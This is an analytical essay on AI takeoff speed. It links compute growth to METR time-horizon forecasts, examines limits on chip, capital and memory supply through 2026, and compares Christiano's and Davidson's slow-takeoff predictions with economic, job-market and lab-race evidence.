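Progress in AI would then keep pace with the growth of compute. No lab could build a model far beyond its previous one, because it could not suddenly get the chips to train it or algorithms good enough to make up for having fewer chips. AI systems doing research would speed up the search for better algorithms only gradually, since they would compete for chips with their own experiments. Every very powerful system would have a slightly weaker predecessor that people had already used for some months.

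If one premise fails, the others may not be enough to support the conclusion. For instance, slow chip deliveries would not hold back a lab that could find powerful algorithms on a fixed number of chips. The argument also ties the speed of progress to the growth of compute but includes no figure for either.

### From compute growth to time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, published in November 2025 by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, puts numbers on the link. Its model has four quantities. *Y* is METR's 50 percent time horizon, *C* is the compute that a developer uses for training, *E* is the compute it uses for experiments, and *A* is a multiplier for better algorithms, so that *AC* is effective compute. The first assumption is that the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

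*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

The second assumption is about how algorithms improve:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Both are positive. The equation has no term for researchers.

The derivation takes three steps, in which *g* with a subscript means a quantity's exponential growth rate:

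1. Dividing the second equation by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. This rate holds steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means that λ*g*_E = β*g*_A. Algorithms therefore settle into growth at *g*_A = (λ/β)*g*_E. With compute growing as fast as it has been, the adjustment takes only months.
2. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. Effective compute grows at the rate *g*_C + *g*_A, so the horizon grows at *g*_Y = γ(*g*_C + *g*_A).
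3. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, both grow at the same rate *g* as the total. The horizon then grows at *g*_Y = γ(1 + λ/β)*g*.

The time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so γ, the ratio of their growth rates, must have been roughly constant too. If γ stays constant, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

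Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, ten times as much research compute would eventually lengthen the time horizon about 7.7 times. Larger training runs would contribute a factor of about 2.8, and better algorithms a factor of about 2.7.

The match between past trends is weak evidence for the model. Any two quantities that grow exponentially have growth rates in a constant ratio, whether or not one causes the other. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker therefore ran a separate test on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute, so differences in horizon should come mainly from compute. The researchers estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

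The model predicts a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. After accounting for differences between model families and benchmarks, a single slope for all the AI models explained about 91 percent of the remaining variation. Correcting for Meta's use of the same training text for its small and large Llama models raised this to 95 percent. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the authors do not consider the test decisive.

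### What a slowdown would do

Suppose the exponential growth rate of compute halves, for example from ninefold a year to threefold. In the model, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves, so a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months. Going from 8-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work, takes log₂(167/8) ≈ 4.4 doublings. That would take about 31 months at the old pace and about 61 at the new one.

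For a more realistic forecast, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in the press. In these projections, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028, then more slowly. If the old trend continued, AI would complete one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2029. With OpenAI's projected compute, it would do so in 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

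Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens in the slow period. If compute growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due one year later would slip by one year, and one due five years later would slip by five. If each increase in compute also helps less than the last, as the Llama and Qwen results suggest, the delays grow. In that version of the model, even the milestone for one-week tasks arrives seven years late instead of two.

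All these projections assume that no software intelligence explosion occurs, and the paper describes its model as accurate only until one begins, if one does. Another version of the model includes human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI had been growing 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50, and ten times as much research labour on the same chips would eventually make the horizon a little less than twice as long. This gain is modest, but the calculation doesn't include a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more labour, which then produces better AI.

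### Where the trend stands now

METR published its latest measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. When it doubled every seven months, it grew only about 3.3-fold a year.

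The dates in the 2025 projections are therefore probably too late. A 40-hour horizon would have to double about twice more to reach 167 hours, or one month of work, which would take seven or eight months at the current pace. AI would then do one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections starts. A slowdown in 2028 could still delay AI's ability to do longer tasks.

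The faster trend is also a problem for the model, because if the horizon now grows almost twice as fast, compute should too. A forum post also called *METR Time Horizons* suggests that labs got a temporary boost by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. On this view, the pace will drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. The 3.6-month figure does not show a drop yet.

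AI may also be speeding up research. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that the pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled while its training compute grew no faster than before. Davidson thinks this counts against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps without faster compute growth, but does not rule out compute capping the speed-up later. The figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

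The doubling time looks fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, since one plausible kind of error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. METR often has to estimate the human times for long tasks. In its January revision, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more.

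A week-long horizon does not mean that AI can replace an employee for a week. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80 percent reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected because tasks inside a company are messier than benchmark tasks, but this one is very large.

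### Steady progress can still be fast

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that progress will be steady, not that it will be slow. Steady progress can also take AI past a threshold where its effects change abruptly.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. An employer who treated that standard as a strict threshold would use no AI, even as the index rose year after year. One more ordinary improvement could then make AI worth using for many jobs at once.

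Research has a similar threshold. Suppose AI does part of a research project in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project goes five times as fast when AI does 80 percent of the work, ten times as fast at 90 percent, and a hundred times as fast at 99 percent. If AI's share rises by one percentage point a month, the speed doubles in the first ten months after 80 percent, then increases tenfold in the next nine. The need for compute could prevent this acceleration. If experiments that AI cannot speed up take a tenth of the original time, the project can never go more than ten times as fast. Even a tenfold speed-up would be enormous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers AI that drives a century of technological progress in a few years, which could happen without any sudden jump.

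How long a takeoff lasts also depends on how much more effective compute superintelligence needs than human-level AI, which nobody knows. If it needs a thousand times as much, and effective compute grows tenfold a year (the conservative estimate in *From AGI to ASI*), takeoff lasts three years. At 30-fold a year it lasts two years, and at threefold a little over six. If superintelligence needs only ten times as much, takeoff lasts one year at tenfold growth, eight months at 30-fold and about two years at threefold.

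## How fast compute is growing and what limits it

The argument for a gradual takeoff depends on compute growing steadily, and so far it has. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The leading labs' stocks have grown faster, and the largest training runs faster still, but neither can grow faster than the world's supply forever.

### Three growth rates

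The compute used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a range of fourfold to sixfold), or about 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Estimates for the last two years are the least certain because labs have published little about how they train their newest models. In mid-2026, the largest run with a public estimate was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 is a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI.

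OpenAI is the only leading lab that has published its capacity over several years. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's data centres had about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Newer chips do more work per watt, so computing power rose faster than electricity use, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 and then 1.7 million, roughly quadrupling each year. Google DeepMind had perhaps 1.6 million at the end of 2025 and Anthropic 1.2 million, but both estimates are rough.

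The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 and is now growing a little more slowly. If the flow of new chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth rate gradually falls to match it. The stock would rise from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 53 million at the end of 2026 (2.7-fold growth) and 137 million a year later (2.6-fold). This fits the latest measurement in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which lists growth of 2.6-fold in a year.

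| What is growing | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 months |
| OpenAI's stock, 2023 to 2025 | about 4-fold | 6 months |
| World stock, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| World stock, latest year | 2.6-fold | 9 months |
| New chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |

The flow may have slowed further, but Epoch AI does not consider the signs statistically significant, and they may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, reaches customers. Growth often comes in spurts. The computing power a dollar buys barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over.

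The compute used in training runs can grow faster than the world's stock of chips because a lab can rent a larger share of those chips, give a larger share of its own chips to one run, or train for longer. Training times have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If a run takes longer than that, a rival who starts later with better chips and methods can finish with a better model. If training times stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

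### Why large additions take years

A lab can get a little more compute almost at once, but a lot more takes years. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the lead time at each scale of investment:

| What the lab has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
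| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Google's cloud customers can reserve chips six hours to three days ahead, but a cluster of a million chips needs its own site and more than a gigawatt of power. Existing chip factories are too small to support $300 billion of spending, and even upgrading one means waiting 12 to 18 months for equipment, most of it from the Dutch company ASML.

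Lead times slow compute growth because investors want to see results before they spend more. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors are unlikely to pay for it all at once. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase and see what the resulting products earn before deciding whether to spend more. Each round lasts longer when the chips take longer to arrive.

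Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. This roughly matches the table, where four tenfold increases, from $30 million to $300 billion, raise the lead time from almost nothing to four or five years.

Its main example is a trillion-dollar cluster. In 2025 OpenAI had a little over $15 billion worth of compute, and that stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would take 5.3 years to grow 67-fold and reach a trillion dollars, around 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay the cluster until around 2035.

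A simplified calculation shows where the extra years come from. Suppose the first 2.2-fold increase in the stock takes one year, and each later one takes an extra year for every tenfold the stock has already grown. The first five increases then take 1.0, 1.3, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.4 years. After these 8.4 years, the stock is about $770 billion. The remaining growth takes most of another year, so the cluster arrives in late 2034.

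The result depends heavily on the one-year figure, which is a guess. Epoch AI gives eight months elsewhere in the same analysis, and it considers four months plausible. At four months, the simplified calculation gives a date of early 2032.

### How the 2025 forecast has held up

The slowdown has not happened so far. The 2.2-fold growth rate is based on OpenAI's spending on compute, which rose from about $6 billion a year in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple what it spent in 2025. If it does, its spending will have grown faster than the earlier 2.2-fold rate.

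Very large sites haven't become slower to build. Epoch AI now puts the building time for a gigawatt data centre at about two years, the low end of its earlier range. In 2025 it expected Meta's Hyperion cluster in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects the site to have capacity equivalent to 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice that of today's largest site.

This does not refute the forecast, because the longest delays apply to investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Labs have also avoided some of the wait by renting chips that other companies had already installed. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Labs can do this only while other companies have chips they are willing to rent out. In a small sign of delay, Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside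 suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

### Spending more than comes in

Two trends explain nearly all of the growth in new compute. Capital spending (on buildings and equipment) by the largest cloud companies has grown about 70 percent a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 percent more computing power each year. Together, these trends make new compute grow about 2.5-fold a year (1.70 × 1.49). Measured in doublings, a little over half of that growth depends on companies continuing to increase their spending.

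*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. That is also 84 percent of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. If spending grew 70 percent in 2025, it reached about $425 billion that year. The companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, about 70 percent more than that.

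The companies' income has not kept up with their spending. Epoch AI found that the cash their businesses generate was growing only 23 percent a year, and projected in June 2026 that spending would overtake it around the third quarter. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) compares the quarterly results, which show that this happened on schedule. Three of the five companies it covers had negative free cash flow, meaning that their capital spending exceeded the cash their businesses generated.

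| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Together the four companies spent about $26 billion more than they took in. Free cash flow turned negative sooner than Epoch AI's trend lines implied, which was early 2027 for Alphabet and late 2027 for Meta. Alphabet's shortfall includes a $5.2 billion European fine that will not recur, while Microsoft's surplus partly reflects the late deliveries. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, reports that investors have begun to worry, and Alphabet's shares fell more than 12 percent in a day.

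Companies can borrow to cover the gap, and so far lenders have been willing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic. Anthropic's yearly revenue was below $9 billion when it announced the project. Investors lent $34.5 billion for the chips, and Broadcom, the chip supplier, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75 percent interest on most of the protected debt and 8.5 percent on the unprotected part. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

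Cloud company executives were gloomier, telling The Information at a panel that capital, rather than compute, was becoming the main bottleneck. A gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and meeting one forecast of demand for 2030 would take nearly $7 trillion. These companies are smaller than Amazon or Google and have to raise most of their money from outside, so a shortage of capital would affect them first. For the largest firms, the evidence favours Epoch AI's view for the next year or so, but it is much weaker for 2028 and beyond, when the sums would be several times larger.

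### Memory, electricity and packaging

An AI chip needs fast memory to hold the model and the text it is working on. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, cites an analyst's forecast that AI will take more than half of the world's memory production in 2026 and 69 percent in 2027. This demand has already made laptops and phones more expensive.

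The forecast implies that AI cannot keep growing by outbidding phone makers for memory. Once AI takes 69 percent of memory production, taking all the rest would give it only 45 percent more. After that, growth has to come from new factories or from chips that use memory better. Chip designers have made some progress on using memory better. The world's capacity for running AI agents, a measure that accounts for memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in the year that raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

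Electricity has been less of an obstacle than many people expected. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power has doubled every seven months. Computing per watt at the record sites has therefore grown by over 40 percent a year. The analyst Dylan Patel thinks the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year from gas plants, reopened nuclear plants and a better grid, according to a podcast summary, *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*. He expects memory and processor production to be the limits by 2030. A local grid can still delay a data centre by years.

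Packaging is the step that joins a processor to its memory. A shortage of packaging capacity limited Nvidia's output in 2023 and 2024. Manufacturers can add packaging lines faster than they can build a leading-edge chip factory, so packaging is more likely to delay deliveries by some months than to limit how fast compute grows over the decade.

All of these limits slow growth gradually, unlike a sudden loss of Taiwan's chip factories or of investors' money.

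### From spare compute to scarce compute

Second Thoughts argues that AI had plenty of spare capacity to grow into until that capacity ran short in 2026. Most of it was in factories. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the chip industry was already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could switch its production lines to AI. AI compute could therefore grow many times faster than the chip industry itself. Labs still had to wait for factories to make the chips, which they would not have had to do with idle chips in a data centre.

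Demand then exceeded supply, largely because of agents. One instruction to a coding agent can keep a model running for hours, while a question to a chatbot takes seconds of computing. By May 2026, renting an AI chip for an hour cost about 30 percent more than at the start of the year. Even four-year-old H100s became more expensive to rent, although owners had expected them to lose value. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's customers had run into usage limits and outages.

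Labs must order computing capacity before they know how many customers they will have. If they order too little, they can ration use, steer people to smaller models or take chips away from research. Monthly subscriptions make rationing hard to avoid, because a customer who uses the service ten times as much costs the company about ten times as much but pays the same fee, as Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* explains.

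Research may already be getting a smaller share of compute. At OpenAI, its share fell from more than half in 2024 to about half in 2025, while total compute quadrupled. If the 2024 share was two thirds, research compute grew only threefold. If algorithmic progress depends on experiments, rapid growth in customer demand can therefore slow that progress even while the lab's total compute grows quickly.

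By the end of November the shortage seemed to be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described an oversupply that had built up within weeks. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers said some start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that Anthropic was handing chips back and that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had cut its rent for Blackwell chips by nearly 30 percent. New limits on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad may free up more chips.

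Rents have fallen for only a few weeks, so it is too early to tell whether this is a glut or a pause between generations of chips. On 18 November Epoch AI still said demand was outstripping supply. The fall is weak evidence about demand in 2028, but it does show that the compute shortage of mid-2026 may not last.

### How long steady growth can last

The fivefold growth of training runs will probably slow first, around 2027, when training times stop getting longer. A lab could delay the slowdown for a year or two by using more of its chips for a single run.

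The leading labs' compute stocks can keep growing at their current pace a little longer. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, they would hold 80 percent by early 2029. Well before then, their growth would have to slow towards the world's rate, or the world's rate would have to rise. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining fourfold growth at that point would require more than doubling capital spending every year, which would be possible only if AI had started to speed up the whole economy.

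Memory is likely to be the first limit on growth in the world's stock of compute, in 2027 or 2028, because AI will by then have taken most of the existing production. Money is the next most likely limit. If the four companies' spending kept growing 70 percent a year, it would reach about $1.2 trillion in 2027, $2.1 trillion in 2028 and $3.6 trillion in 2029, when it would be more than 3 percent of world output. If their cash flow also kept growing at 23 percent a year, their spending would be nearly twice their cash flow by late 2028. Income could grow faster, though. Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Google's cloud revenue doubled in the year to September 2026. Leading-edge chip factories would limit growth later, since Second Thoughts gives 2030 as the usual estimate of when AI will be using most of their output.

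Growth of about 2.5-fold a year is therefore plausible until 2027 or 2028, but doubtful after that unless AI's earnings rise very quickly. The slowdown would be gradual. Suppose that sales of new compute grow 2.5-fold in both 2026 and 2027, and that spending on chips then stays flat while each dollar still buys 49 percent more computing power every year. The world's stock of compute would grow 1.9-fold in 2028, 1.7-fold in 2029 and 1.6-fold in 2030.

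## What a slow takeoff world would look like

If the supply of compute keeps progress gradual, AI should change the world for some years before anyone builds superintelligence. Christiano sketched that world in 2018, and Davidson built a numerical model of it in 2023. People can now check both sets of predictions against the economy, the job market and the race between labs.

### Christiano's picture

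Christiano expected the strongest AI to arrive in a world that was already changing at an alarming speed. He argued that before AI can make the world economy grow 100 percent in a year, a weaker version will make it grow perhaps 50 percent, probably years earlier rather than months or decades. Growth of 50 percent would add about $50 trillion of output in one year, roughly what the United States and China now produce together. At that stage, people would still do the work that AI did badly, but most industries and armies would already depend on it.

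Several developers would stay close together in a slow takeoff, because useful AI earns money, which would give rivals both the funds and a reason to copy whatever worked. A lead would also be worth less than in a fast takeoff. Christiano describes the fast view as one in which growth leaps from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30. If a developer's strength grew by 3,000 percent in a year, it would be 31 times as strong as a rival one year behind. At 50 percent growth, it would be only 1.5 times as strong. By the time a developer built a fairly crude forerunner of AGI, everyone else would have strong AI too. Christiano thought even such a system could have let its owner dominate the world of 2018, which had no comparable AI.

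A year's lead would still matter more than it does today, when the economy grows only 3 percent a year. The claim that rivals will keep up is easier to doubt than the rest of the slow takeoff scenario, because a lab could reserve its best systems for its own research, leaving competitors nothing to copy.

### How Davidson's model works

Davidson built a quantitative model of a similar scenario. It starts with an estimate of how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20 percent of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, but anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible.

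Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for this figure is weak. OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as to train GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which would take 90,000 times as much compute. Comparisons of brain size and ability in people and animals suggest a factor of only about 100. The best guess lies between the two.

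The next step is to work out how quickly developers would cover the distance. Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three inputs:

effective compute = quality of software × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

At first, all three grow because people put more money and effort into them. Once AI can automate about 6 percent of the economy's tasks, the model assumes that investors and governments "wake up" to its value. The share of the world's chips used in the largest training run then triples every year until it reaches a ceiling, after which spending on chips doubles about every three years.

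AI then starts to speed up its own development. If AI does a share *x* of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so research goes at least 1/(1 − *x*) times as fast. AI can also do far more work on its tasks than people did, which raises the gain to as much as 1/(1 − *x*)³ under Davidson's assumptions. Automating half of research makes it 2 to 8 times as fast, and automating three quarters makes it 4 to 64 times as fast. The same formula applies to the whole economy. Higher output leaves more money for chips and larger training runs, which produce AI that can automate more tasks.

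Davidson built up the estimate in stages, and they show how much this feedback matters:

| Version of the model | Time from 20 to 100 percent of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 8 years |
| Full model, no help from AI | 12 years |
| Full model, with help from AI | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied assumptions | 3 years |

In the simple calculation, effective compute grows a little over threefold a year, so it takes eight years to grow 10,000-fold. The median run is shorter than the five-year version for two reasons. After Davidson discarded runs in which AI could already have automated a noticeable part of the economy, most of the remaining runs needed a smaller increase in effective compute. In some runs, AI research was also easier to automate than other work.

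In a tenth of the runs, takeoff took less than ten months, and in another tenth it took more than 12 years. Davidson then adjusted the results by hand for delays that the model leaves out and for the chance of a sudden jump in ability, which he put at about 6 percent. The median stayed at three years, but the chance of a takeoff shorter than four months rose to about 10 percent.

### Gradual and fast at once

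Nothing in the model jumps, yet the end is extremely fast. Davidson reports how long software quality and world output take to double at various times before AI can automate everything (the figures are medians):

| Years before full automation | Software doubles in | World output doubles in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
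| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

Five years before the end, the economy is growing almost 9 percent a year, faster than the modern world economy has ever grown, so people would have plenty of warning that something unusual was happening. In the last year, software doubles about every ten weeks.

If we interpolate between these figures, output falls just short of doubling in the four years before its first one-year doubling. A typical run of this smooth model would therefore narrowly count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's output test. The result is rough, because each median may come from a different run. Davidson also warns that the growth rates are too high, because the model assumes that companies put new AI to use immediately.

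### How the assumptions have aged

Davidson's model extended Biological Anchors, Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AGI would arrive, by adding AI's help with research. The essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, compares both forecasts' assumptions with what happened. Both were fairly close on how much companies would spend and how quickly chips would become cheaper. But they badly underestimated progress in algorithms, expecting efficiency to grow about 30 percent a year when it has actually about tripled each year.

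Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over five years, those rates multiply it by 140,000 and 600 respectively. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for more general AI. She said at the time that she had spent less effort on this number than on any other major part of the forecast.

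Investors also moved sooner than expected. Davidson's central run put the "wake-up" in about 2034, but spending on AI data centres was already rising fast in 2025. When John Crox updated the model with newer figures that year, the predicted date of AGI moved from the early 2040s to about 2030, and the predicted time from wake-up to full automation fell from about four years to two or three.

Davidson's assumption that there would be plenty of chips for running AI has also held up poorly, but in the opposite direction. Training AGI with 10³⁶ operations would take so many chips that the lab could afterwards run about 10 trillion copies. Crox estimates that AGI needs only about 2 × 10³² operations, which by the same calculation would leave enough chips for 2 billion copies. That is still an enormous workforce, but newer models also use much more compute per task, and in mid-2026 labs could not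 serve all their existing customers.

On balance, the errors point to a shorter takeoff. When Davidson reran the model assuming AGI was much easier to train, the median time from 20 to 100 percent fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

### Signs to look for

Together, Christiano's picture and Davidson's model suggest seven things to watch:

| Sign | If takeoff is slow | If takeoff is fast |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Growth climbs well above 3 percent for several years | Growth may stay near 3 percent until very late |
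| AI revenue | Trillions of dollars a year before the strongest systems arrive | Could level off far below that |
| Jobs | Many occupations shrink while AI still has clear weaknesses | Few losses until AI can replace almost everyone |
| Leader's margin | Rivals stay close throughout | One developer pulls away near the end |
| Gains in ability | Many useful systems between weak and superhuman | Few systems in between, or very little time between them |
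| Accidents | Small ones come before catastrophic ones | The first serious one may be catastrophic |
| Laws | Governments can pass rules, see the results and revise them | Only rules already in force make a difference |

Almost anything could happen before the final stage of a fast takeoff, so many observations are consistent with both fast and slow takeoff. The most useful signs are those that a slow takeoff requires.

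### Output and revenue

Faster output growth is the clearest missing sign of a slow takeoff. The world economy is still growing at about its usual 3 percent a year, which leaves little time for a slow takeoff if AGI is close. Suppose the first one-year doubling of output begins in January 2029. For the takeoff to count as slow by Christiano's test, output must already have doubled over four years, most likely 2025 to 2028. After two years of 3 percent growth, the economy would have to grow about 37 percent in 2027 and again in 2028. A takeoff that soon would almost certainly be fast. But if the first one-year doubling doesn't come until the late 2030s, today's ordinary growth is no evidence against a slow takeoff.

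Revenue looks better for the slow view. Christiano guessed that the large general-purpose AI systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023 and could reach $10 billion two or three years later. He proposed treating this growth as evidence. Suppose that on the fast view, AI's yearly revenue before takeoff could stop anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. If revenue passes $10 billion without a takeoff, half of that range is ruled out, which favours slow takeoff by two to one. At $100 billion the factor is three to one. Someone who began with a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff would lower it to one in five at $10 billion and one in seven at $100 billion.

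Revenue has kept growing since then. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was by itself bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by early 2026. That is more than Christiano expected the whole field to earn in 2023.

The researcher Steven Byrnes objected to Christiano's calculation. He expects AGI to need methods quite different from today's language models, so he thinks a fast takeoff could happen no matter how much those models earn first. They might become as important as the internet, then level off, and some other kind of AI might take off later. Christiano replied that the fast view does need weaker AI to stop short of transforming the world, so each new level of revenue should make a ceiling just above it less believable. His reply is convincing for someone with no particular ceiling in mind, but less convincing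 against Byrnes, who has a specific reason to expect one. AI's revenue is also still tiny compared with the tens of trillions of dollars a year that Christiano's picture requires.

### Software and jobs

AI has improved most at programming, so its economic effects should appear there first. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied several generations of AI coding tools. AI raised developers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent, but software releases by only 30 percent. If both figures describe the same developers, each release now involves more than twice as much coding activity. Downloads did not keep pace either, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*.

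In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 companies. They used the different dates on which companies adopted AI tools to separate AI's effect from other trends. Coding became more productive, but the gains only partly reached output and employment. Code review held back the gains from AI agents, as colleagues took longer to check each change, left more comments and sent more of the code back for revision.

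Early in a slow takeoff, we should see this pattern of large gains on one task but small gains overall, because people still do the next task in the chain. The pattern is weaker evidence about later stages. If AI learns to review code as well as it writes it, human review will no longer limit output, which could then rise quickly without any unusual improvement in the AI itself.

The job market is a more ambiguous sign. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios described in *1m+ missing jobs*, found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicted. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs.

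The report names AI only as a possible cause. The decline began in 2023, when AI could do little office work unaided and interest rates had just risen steeply, so AI probably does not explain all of it. Even if it did, 1.5 million is about 1 percent of American jobs, which is consistent with either the start of a slow takeoff or a fast one in which AI has had a modest effect so far.

### The race and the pace

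The best public models are very close in capability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late October 2026. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which took first place. By 18 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second and another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, was third. No company has held a large lead for long, as Christiano expected.

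But these rankings cover only the models that companies let outsiders test. If AI is now speeding up research inside one lab, as METR's study of Anthropic suggests, that lab could pull ahead for months before its public models showed it. Theft, however, could keep the race close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. The leader's margin would then be too small to give it extra time for safety work.

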